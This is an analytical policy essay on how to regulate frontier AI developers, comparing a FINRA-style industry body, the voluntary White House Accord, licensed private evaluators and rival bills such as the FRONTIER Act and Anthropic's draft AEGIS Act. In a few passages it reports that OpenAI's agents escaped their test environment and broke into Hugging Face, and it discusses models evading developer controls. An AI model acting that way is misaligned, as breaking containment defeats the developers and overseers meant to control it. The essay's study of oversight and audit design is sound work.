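Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, was reviewing. The plan would create an independent AI regulator that reported to the SEC. Bloomberg could not establish how the regulator would be funded, what it would test or what the SEC would do. Its sources said the plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised government orders.

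The first reactions were surprisingly warm. Kahn reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's idea, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks saw merit in it as an alternative to direct government regulation. But Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called it a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that would race ahead regardless of harm.

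Officials briefed Trump and several AI companies on the plan in mid-August. When Trump phoned Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that week or the next, Zuckerberg said he opposed it, according to a White House official cited by Politico and relayed by Mint. Another source said Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but urged him to appoint people who shared his light-touch views. Hassabis's review could take 30 days, and Zuckerberg warned in an August essay that delaying a model by even a month would endanger America's lead over China.

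If the second source is right, Zuckerberg's request about appointments may matter more than his opposition. A company that gets sympathetic people onto a regulator's board can weaken the rules without defeating the law that created the regulator. The reported call is evidence of attempted influence, but it does not show that Zuckerberg changed the outcome.

By early September the White House was considering two models, both industry-run (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). Sacks supported the rival to the FINRA plan, a voluntary scheme like Hollywood's film ratings. According to 张's Chinese summary of American reporting, *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, he praised the film industry's association for heading off more intrusive government intervention. By that measure, a scheme designed to head off intervention could succeed even if it never stopped a dangerous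 model.

The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Bloomberg said the body would report to the SEC, whereas Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, says it would report to a Treasury official. Jay Clayton, who runs the Super Intelligence Force, may still let the industry set up such an organisation (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

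### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fits on a single page. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of protection that each company promised:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems
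- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an outside auditor that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audits and makes managers act on them.

The promises' one advantage over Hassabis's plan is that they cover training. An internal team that took the first promise seriously might have noticed OpenAI's agents leaving their test environment in July.

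Nobody can enforce the accord as it stands. It has no penalties, and no law requires a company to sign it or stops one from leaving. Each company also sets its own standards and hires its own auditor, so a company could comply with a weak standard and a lenient auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The FTC might still pursue a company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. When officials met the companies in December, however, they only set dates for keeping the voluntary promises.

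The table compares the accord with FINRA and the two most detailed plans for an AI version. Mark Thomas, who wrote the second plan during and after his studies at Harvard Law School, has made the fullest public case for the model.

| | FINRA | Hassabis | Thomas | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | Not at first | Yes | No |
| Who writes the standards? | FINRA, with SEC approval | The new body | The new body, with its supervisor's approval | Each company |
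| Who pays? | Members | Mostly the industry | Suppliers of computing power, through a levy | Each company |
| What happens after a breach? | Fines, suspension or a bar | No US release, once a pass is compulsory | Extra tests, fines or suspension of the model | Nothing specified |

### The argument for the model

Thomas argues that competition discourages safety testing, because a developer that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose four developers would each lose $200 million by waiting alone, but nothing if all four waited. Each might prefer that everyone tested, yet none would go first. A voluntary promise doesn't solve this, because any of them can break it. Antitrust law may also stop competitors from agreeing on a delay. A law that made membership compulsory and protected safety agreements from antitrust claims would solve both problems.

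Industry funding could also pay for expert staff. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could let an ordinary agency pay that much, charge the industry fees and skip the usual rule-making delays. But he says Congress has never given a direct regulator these features, while it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations. This is a fair account of American politics, though the FDA's industry fees and special pay scale show that Congress sometimes gives agencies limited versions of them. Countries with more flexible civil services have less reason to choose his model.

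The third advantage is speed. The AI body could update a test immediately, as FINRA does with minor rules, and its supervisor could suspend the change later. Larger changes would still need approval. Thomas would let the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's rule was inadequate. Companies would have a reason to act quickly, since most would rather write the rule themselves.

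Finally, he expects rivals to want one another inspected. If a rule on biological weapons burdened Meta much more than Anthropic, Anthropic would gain from strict enforcement. This could work, partly because competitors are among the few people able to recognise a misleading test result. But the brokers' history shows that rivals in a self-regulatory organisation can also protect one another.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks in the study. Avoiding those prices kept the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. The SEC concluded in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police the dealers properly. It made the association give the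 public more say in its governance and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The dealers were competitors, but they all profited from the lax enforcement. AI developers would also all profit from lax enforcement of any safety rule that delayed all of their products.

### FINRA's record

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, has long considered FINRA too soft. InvestmentNews' *Better Markets blasts Finra's proposal to strengthen supervision of high-risk brokers* (2018) reports that the group thought FINRA's plans for firms that employ such brokers were too weak and asked for more fundamental changes. FINRA later gained the power to label these firms "restricted". Kahn reports that it labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that qualified. He also quotes Brad Bennett,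 FINRA's former head of enforcement, who thinks some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules.

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public register of brokers to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

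A regulator determined to remove bad advisers would presumably have barred more of them. But the records include settlements with customers, which do not always mean that the adviser did wrong. Nobody outside FINRA could have done this study if FINRA had kept the register secret. *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* (Tierney, 2024) used the same register to examine whom FINRA expels. In disciplinary cases, FINRA gave priority to brokers who had been openly dishonest or had harmed investors. It therefore seems to use its harshest penalty on the right kind of offender, while many others stay in the business.

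A second study by Egan, Matvos and Seru, a 2018 working paper, is more worrying for AI. Customers usually have to take a dispute with their broker to FINRA's arbitration service instead of court. FINRA gives both sides a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes names and ranks the rest. A brokerage with hundreds of past cases knows which arbitrators are generous to customers, while a customer with one case rarely does. Arbitrators are paid only if they are chosen, which gives them a reason not to seem generous. The economists estimated that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by about $60,000. That figure comes from a model of how arbitrators compete for work, so it is less certain than the misconduct data. Still, the remedy is cheap, and an AI body could adopt it by assigning its own examiners and giving developers no right to reject them.

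FINRA also has critics who think it is too strict. At a congressional hearing in 2023, a lawmaker called it "overzealous" and complained that most of its board came from outside the industry (InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra*). In March 2026, some lawmakers questioned whether it should exist, and it has meanwhile been seeking a friendlier relationship with brokers, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026). Friendlier relations may produce better rules, but Laffont and Tirole's theory also predicts them when an industry's allies in Congress can threaten its regulator.

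### Why Cato would not copy FINRA

The libertarian Cato Institute likes the idea of private experts setting technical standards, but warns that self-regulation tends to turn into government regulation. The 1934 securities law largely left stock exchanges to regulate themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Self-regulation proved inadequate in places, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the self-regulatory organisations' rules and penalties.

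Courts also push for government supervision, because the Constitution bars Congress from giving a private body power over unwilling companies without it. In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Supervision takes time, so Cato argues that requiring it removes much of the speed that made self-regulation attractive.

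This objection is strongest against penalties, because a week's delay in stopping a dangerous release could be disastrous, while the same delay in updating a test would rarely matter. Congress could deal with this by letting the supervising agency suspend a model at once and hear the appeal within days.

Cato would prefer several small organisations, each attached to an agency with expertise in a particular risk. One for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Only the government would impose penalties. Splitting the work might reduce the risk of capture, but the same few developers would dominate every organisation, and the organisations would compete for the same scarce testers. Leaving penalties to the government is the better part of the proposal, and it would work equally well with a single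 organisation.

Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws on lessons from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026). He accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI regulation but never the whole of it. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

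The nuclear industry's experience supports his view. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong reason to take it seriously, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against them all. Yet the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to change enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's criticism helped to force out the utility's top executives only after the shutdown. Peer pressure made the industry safer, but it depended on a public regulator that could close a plant.

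### Who controls the board

CFR compares industry-funded testing to the credit ratings that banks bought for their own products before the 2008 crisis. FINRA's public majority is supposed to prevent such conflicts, but CFR warns of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board's priorities shift as a result. A professor might join the AI body's board with no ties to the industry and later accept research money from a cloud company. On a board of 12 public and 10 industry governors, industry governors who vote together need only two public votes for a majority.

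Thomas's own plan could make drift worse. He would appoint a new independent governor only if most of the industry governors agreed, because he wants the companies to respect the people who judge them. There are so few frontier developers that three or four companies could then reject every serious critic. Letting the companies comment on candidates but not vote on them would be safer.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, suggests accounting as a better model. The profession's own organisations wrote international accounting standards from 1973 until 2001, when a separate board took over. Its members had to work full time, give up their ties to accounting firms and take their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Public regulators have been able to veto appointments since 2009. An AI body could apply the same rules to everyone who writes its tests.

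CFR would go further and keep industry money out of standard-setting altogether. Neutral funds would pay for deciding what "safe" means, and companies would pay for shared testing equipment. This is the most useful of CFR's proposals, because writing standards costs little compared with running large models. Thomas's levy on computing power, with a minimum and maximum fixed by law, would help with the part that industry still funds, because no developer could threaten to cut its payment. The levy would not free the body from industry influence, since the largest suppliers of computing power also develop AI models.

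Secret findings are harder to deal with. If a test showed exactly how a model could break into a power grid, the result might be classified, and a public governor without a security clearance could not read it. She would have to vote based on the staff's summary or leave the decision to colleagues with clearances. The law should require enough cleared public governors to keep a public majority in every such case, because these cases matter most.

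A board can also protect the regulator from politicians. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left the president free to dismiss the leaders of nearly every federal agency, so Thomas wants only the board to be able to remove its members. In auditing, by contrast, SEC commissioners appoint the overseers of company auditors. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) notes that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, recently dismissed the overseers' former head. But the supervisor in Thomas's proposal could still reject rules and veto new governors, so a determined president would keep considerable influence.

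### A regulator with four dominant members

Thomas expects an AI self-regulatory organisation to have perhaps a dozen members, three or four of which would probably dominate. The average FINRA member supplies about $394,000, or 0.03%, of FINRA's budget, although large brokerages pay far more than small ones. If four developers split an AI body's budget of $400 million equally, each would pay $100 million, and a late payment from any one of them would cause a crisis.

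The threat of expulsion would also be much weaker. When FINRA expels a small brokerage, its customers can move their accounts elsewhere. If an AI body expelled OpenAI, millions of people and thousands of businesses would lose a product they rely on, and many would complain to their representatives. The body would need penalties it could realistically use, such as requiring extra tests or suspending a single model.

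Rivals also find it easier to keep quiet about one another when there are only a few of them. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by reporting a competitor's breach. If the competitor could retaliate by demanding stricter checks on the developer's next three models, at a cost of $30 million each, the developer would lose $40 million overall by reporting. A broker competing with thousands of others has little reason to fear such retaliation. An AI self-regulatory body could reduce the danger by accepting anonymous reports and choosing its inspections partly at random.

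Thomas sees an advantage in having few members, because the supervisor can watch each of them closely. He says a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But Madoff was already known to regulators. He had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and inexperienced SEC staff missed his fraud despite repeated warnings.

The supervisor therefore needs its own engineers, even if the industry pays for the main testing body. Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, which is poorly prepared for the job. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its first choice for director, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic.

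## Private evaluators licensed by government

Several proposals in Congress and the states would have AI developers examined by competing private evaluators approved by a government agency, rather than by a single industry body. Anthropic and OpenAI already use outside evaluators that they choose themselves, but no federal law sets qualifications for these evaluators or penalises them for missing a danger.

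### From licence to inspection

Suppose a testing firm wants to evaluate models that can write cyberattacks. It applies to a government agency for a licence, explaining its methods, its staff's qualifications and where its money comes from. Once the agency has licensed the firm, a developer hires it to judge the developer's safety measures and gives it access to the model and company records. The agency oversees the firm, perhaps by repeating a few of its tests, and can revoke the firm's licence if it missed an obvious danger.

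A government agency that licenses private evaluators needs fewer engineers than one that tests every model itself, and the private firms can pay industry salaries. Several firms can also try different methods, which is useful while nobody knows which tests work best. But the arrangement gives a developer more people to influence. The developer can lobby for easy licensing standards, hire the most lenient licensed firm, or persuade the agency not to look closely at that firm's work.

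How much harm a lenient evaluator can do depends on whether the law requires it to judge compliance or adequacy. Judging compliance means checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework, while judging adequacy means deciding whether the framework is good enough. For example, a framework might promise that staff will review every alert from the monitoring system within 48 hours. A compliance auditor can compare the times in the logs. An adequacy evaluator has to decide whether 48 hours is fast enough, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within about three days.

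Compliance audits are easier to verify than adequacy assessments, because a second auditor with the same logs should reach the same answer. However, they reward developers for promising very little. Adequacy assessments avoid this problem but rely on judgements that experts can honestly disagree about, so a lenient verdict is hard to expose. A law that asks for both should therefore protect the adequacy evaluator more carefully from capture.

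### Markets for regulation

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants and leaves the methods to licensed private regulators. Every developer has to hire one, and the regulators compete for their business. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explains that these regulators might have the power to fine companies, require audits and revoke licences. It also stresses that such a market would complement the government's own monitoring of AI rather than replace it.

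Outcome targets work well when failures are common enough to count. A government could set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and check whether a private regulator's clients met it. It could not do this for a catastrophe that should never happen, because a careless regulator's clients might have a perfect record until the catastrophe occurred. For frontier AI, the government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods.

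*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer could choose oversight by a private body licensed by the government. In return, it would be protected from tort lawsuits, in which injured people seek damages, over customers' misuse of its model. If a criminal used the developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not normally sue the developer. The protection would not cover a reckless or deceitful developer, and the government could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations.

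Ball would regulate the company rather than each model. Developers already update their models almost weekly, and computing-power thresholds missed some reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. Regulating the company would also cover its internal models and research practices. He wants several private bodies to compete because he thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly.

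Under the voluntary approach, a certificate from a lenient body would protect a developer as well as one from a strict body, so developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient examiner that could keep its licence. A developer that did not fear lawsuits could stay out altogether, and that might be the developer that most needed examining. The public would also give up a right to compensation before anyone knew whether the private bodies were effective.

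### Paying regulators to be vigilant

Bova and colleagues use a mathematical model to study when private regulators would invest in good tests. The model has 50 regulators, 50 AI companies, and a government that decides how to pay the regulators. Regulators move first, each choosing high or low quality. High quality costs a regulator one unit of profit and, in the main example, gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A low-quality regulator avoids that cost but catches no unsafe companies.

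Companies see the regulator's choice before they act. They can always act safely, always act unsafely, or act safely only when they face a high-quality regulator. An unsafe company develops its product faster, so it usually beats a safe rival to a large prize, but it also risks a disaster. If the regulator catches it, the company has to slow down and may lose the race.

The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Alternatively, it can use what the paper calls vigilant incentives, paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back from any that fails to detect unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, the paper's formulas give regulators these profits:

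| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row explains why bounties fail. A good regulator frightens companies into behaving safely, so it has nobody to catch and cannot recover the cost of its tests. It stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. With vigilant incentives, the good regulator keeps its payment because its clients are safe, while the bad one has to return the money. The payment works as long as

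g > (r<sub>l</sub> − r<sub>h</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>l</sub><sup>2</sup>),

where g is the payment, r<sub>l</sub> and r<sub>h</sub> are the profits of low- and high-quality regulators before it, and p<sub>l</sub> is the chance that a low-quality regulator catches an unsafe company. Here p<sub>l</sub> is zero, so the payment only has to exceed the one unit that good tests cost.

Bova and colleagues then let regulators and companies gradually copy their highest-earning peers. They focus on cases where the public would prefer caution but companies would rather race. Bounties change almost nothing in these cases. Vigilant incentives lead many regulators to invest, and companies become safer. Some regulators still become complacent, because a lazy one earns 1.2 as long as all its clients happen to be safe. Vigilant incentives also have a drawback where the risk of disaster is low, since good regulators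 then slow down companies that could safely have gone faster.

These payoffs do not account for capture. A regulator's profit depends on its costs and the government's payment, and no company can offer it a favour or switch to another regulator. The calculation also assumes that the government always finds out when a low-quality regulator has missed something.

To relax both assumptions, let q be the chance that the government discovers the failure, and let f be the value of the extra business that leniency attracts. When companies are safe only under a good regulator, that regulator earns g − 1, while a lenient one expects g(1 − q) + f. Being a good regulator is therefore more profitable only if gq > 1 + f. With a payment of 1.2 units and no extra business, the government would have to discover more than 83% of failures. If it discovered half, the payment would have to exceed 2 units, or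 3 if leniency also brought in business worth 0.5.

Vigilant incentives are still the better of the two, and the reasoning behind them applies to licences as well as payments. But they depend on officials who can spot what a licensed expert overlooked, so a government that licenses evaluators still needs expertise of its own. A payment also cannot easily outweigh the influence a developer has when it chooses its own evaluator.

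### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. From 2009 to 2011, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it and leaving the rest under the old rules.

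In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many reported readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer expect a favorable report, and the worst polluters cut the most. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

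The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A technician can repeat a chimney measurement with a second instrument, but two skilled engineers may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. Repeat checks would work best for compliance audits and for tests with a clear result, such as whether a model completed a cyberattack.

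Random assignment would help even if only three or four evaluators could do the work, because a developer could not reward a lenient one with next year's contract. Assignments could last two or three years to give evaluators time to learn how a company works. The greatest benefit of random assignment may be that it removes a kind of influence that is almost impossible to prove. A developer that deliberately hired the most lenient evaluator would meet the intent requirement of the Carpenter–Moss test, but it could always claim to have chosen the best one.

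### Credit ratings and breast implants

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. From 1975, American regulators used certain agencies' ratings in official rules, such as those setting how much capital a brokerage needed. By then the companies that sold bonds were paying for the ratings and could take their business to another agency. A federal inquiry into the 2008 crisis reported that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

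That figure alone does not prove bias, because the agencies also relied on bad forecasts of house prices. An earlier change allows a clearer comparison. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that in the years between, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is only one episode, but it fits the Gujarat results well.

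Bova and colleagues also conclude from the crisis that established evaluators may miss new kinds of risk once the old ones seem under control. An AI evaluator that was good at testing chatbots in 2024 might be just as poorly prepared to test a thousand cooperating agents.

In May 2010, the US Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to rate complex securities. The final law replaced the assignment system with a study and left the decision to the SEC, which never introduced such a system. Issuers therefore kept the right to choose their rating agencies, even though the Senate had supported an obvious fix after the financial crisis.

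A licence does not guarantee a thorough inspection. European governments designate private certifiers for medical devices, and manufacturers choose and pay them. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The company knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusually high number of the implants were rupturing. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was a victim of the fraud. European rules now require unannounced visits, and an AI law could easily include the same requirement.

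### Which tests the government should run

Merlin Stein and four colleagues studied nine auditing systems in other industries for a 2024 paper on whether public or private bodies should evaluate advanced AI. They recommend dividing the work according to how much danger is involved, how secret the information is and how hard it is to check a company's claims. Public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, particularly those that need grey-box or white-box access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could handle security audits, reviews of company management and black-box tests, under public supervision.

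Under this division, a private firm would check whether staff read the monitoring alerts, and government scientists would test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. This makes sense because the methods and results of weapons tests have to be kept secret. No country has tried this split for AI at scale, so the paper's comparisons with other industries cannot show that it would work.

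Stein and colleagues also estimate that large jurisdictions such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work. Licensing private evaluators would therefore save the government less than supporters may hope. The same employees could repeat a sample of private tests and advise on which licences to revoke. The Bova model assumes that someone does both jobs.

### The FRONTIER Act

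The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the House of Representatives, is the most detailed attempt to put licensed evaluators into federal law. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill separates checking compliance from checking adequacy. A forerunner published in June would have had licensed organisations do both, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

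The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A covered developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and taken in more than $50 million must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. The auditor needs relevant experience but no licence. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion must also retain an IVO to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. The IVO needs a licence from a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

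An IVO would have a right to timely access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff. It would send its reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of the plan. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

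The bill contains serious measures for policing evaluators. The under secretary could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had approved proved inadequately safe, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The revocation rule is close to a vigilant incentive, with a licence at stake instead of a payment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes another check, a yearly GAO report on whether the evaluators remain independent of the industry.

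Several other provisions are weaker:

- **Choice:** The developer chooses its own IVO. Nothing in the bill provides for random or government assignment.
- **Payment:** Developers may not link a compliance auditor's pay to the result. The bill has no matching ban for IVOs, although their verdicts are easier to bend. It leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations.
- **Repairs:** A developer must respond to an IVO's recommendations, but the penalty clause does not cover a developer that honestly reports that it will leave a problem unrepaired.
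- **Lawsuits:** People harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would risk the work, but this leaves the licence as almost the only thing a careless IVO could lose.
- **Timing:** The duty to hire an IVO begins up to a year after the government first licenses one that can take on clients. An administration that licensed nobody could postpone it indefinitely.

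The definition of adequacy is also generous, because a developer passes if its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this definition could allow a model with expected benefits of $100 billion to pass despite a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, since the expected loss is $50 billion. An evaluator can measure whether a safeguard works, but how much risk the public should accept for a profitable product is a political question, so the under secretary should set a maximum risk and leave the IVO to judge whether the developer stays below it.

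An IVO cannot itself stop a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The danger would have to involve a weapon, a cyberattack or similar crime without human oversight, or a model escaping control. A first order could last 45 days. After any hearing, a final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with new evidence. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison.

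A company could quickly get a hearing inside the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Unless it had a constitutional claim, the company could challenge the order in court only once it was final. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to repeat the June action against Anthropic on that ground would have to follow the published procedure.

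*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill would let the government see much more than it could act on. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have had to be reported. But Commerce could not have suspended the agents' work unless officials could also show that it threatened a catastrophe.

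### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a rival bill, the draft AEGIS Act, which Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically review developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the amount did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

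The AEGIS draft would allow the government to block a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These figures match the FRONTIER Act's, so the main difference is who decides. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before blocking a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

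Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluator. The draft would also require the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objects that the draft would not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

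The draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and it appears to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic said in its June framework that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, complains that the draft is weaker than that framework and in places weaker than existing state laws.

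The most damaging criticism is that evaluators could certify their own qualifications, because the draft contains no licensing standards and would not let Commerce write any later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The evidence from Gujarat and the rating agencies suggests he is right. Anthropic's framework had mentioned evaluator licensing as a task Congress might take over from the states.

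Bullock also makes the best case for the draft. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected, Bullock calls it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers have offered. It would keep evaluators at work continuously and give them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would. Hashim adds that it has useful provisions on security, containment failures and the dangers of automated AI research. Bullock can see why somebody who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he disliked.

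Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against the company than that it will fail to enforce them against the whole industry. That fear is reasonable after the administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. It justifies a quick review by a judge, but not an unusually one-sided legal test or leaving out licences.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied a few days after the leak. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legal language at policymakers' request and did not include everything the company would like to see in law. He promised to revise the override of state law to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the blocking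 power was meant to let Commerce ask a court to stop a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, using an evaluator's assessment as support.

Cimino also said that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass a bill that puts no limits on state or federal regulation. This may be true, but an opening compromise usually becomes the most the other side will accept. The promised changes would address part of the criticism by letting a state license evaluators even if Commerce did not, although developers might then face different standards in each state.

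The table compares the two federal texts.

| | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses the evaluator | Nobody | Commerce Department | Nobody (evaluators register with Commerce) |
| Who chooses it | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays it | Developer, regardless of result | Developer, under rules still to come | Developer, regardless of result |
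| Access | Records, systems and staff, with security limits | Unredacted records, systems and staff, with narrower limits | Company information, on terms that Bullock prefers to the FRONTIER Act's |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

### Illinois and California

Illinois went further than SB 53 and the RAISE Act by requiring independent audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes these audits as the main distinguishing feature of SB 315, which the state's legislature passed shortly before the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act appeared. It adds that the federal proposal built on the Illinois requirement. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names all three state measures as examples of what the FRONTIER Act would override. The Act would override new state requirements for developers on outside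 audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, but not child-safety laws or laws that apply to everyone.

California legislators have tried two approaches to private evaluators. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, resembled Ball's voluntary market. The attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Developers could decline to take part, and the most a certifying organisation could do about a dangerous model would be to withdraw its certificate. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, supported the bill.

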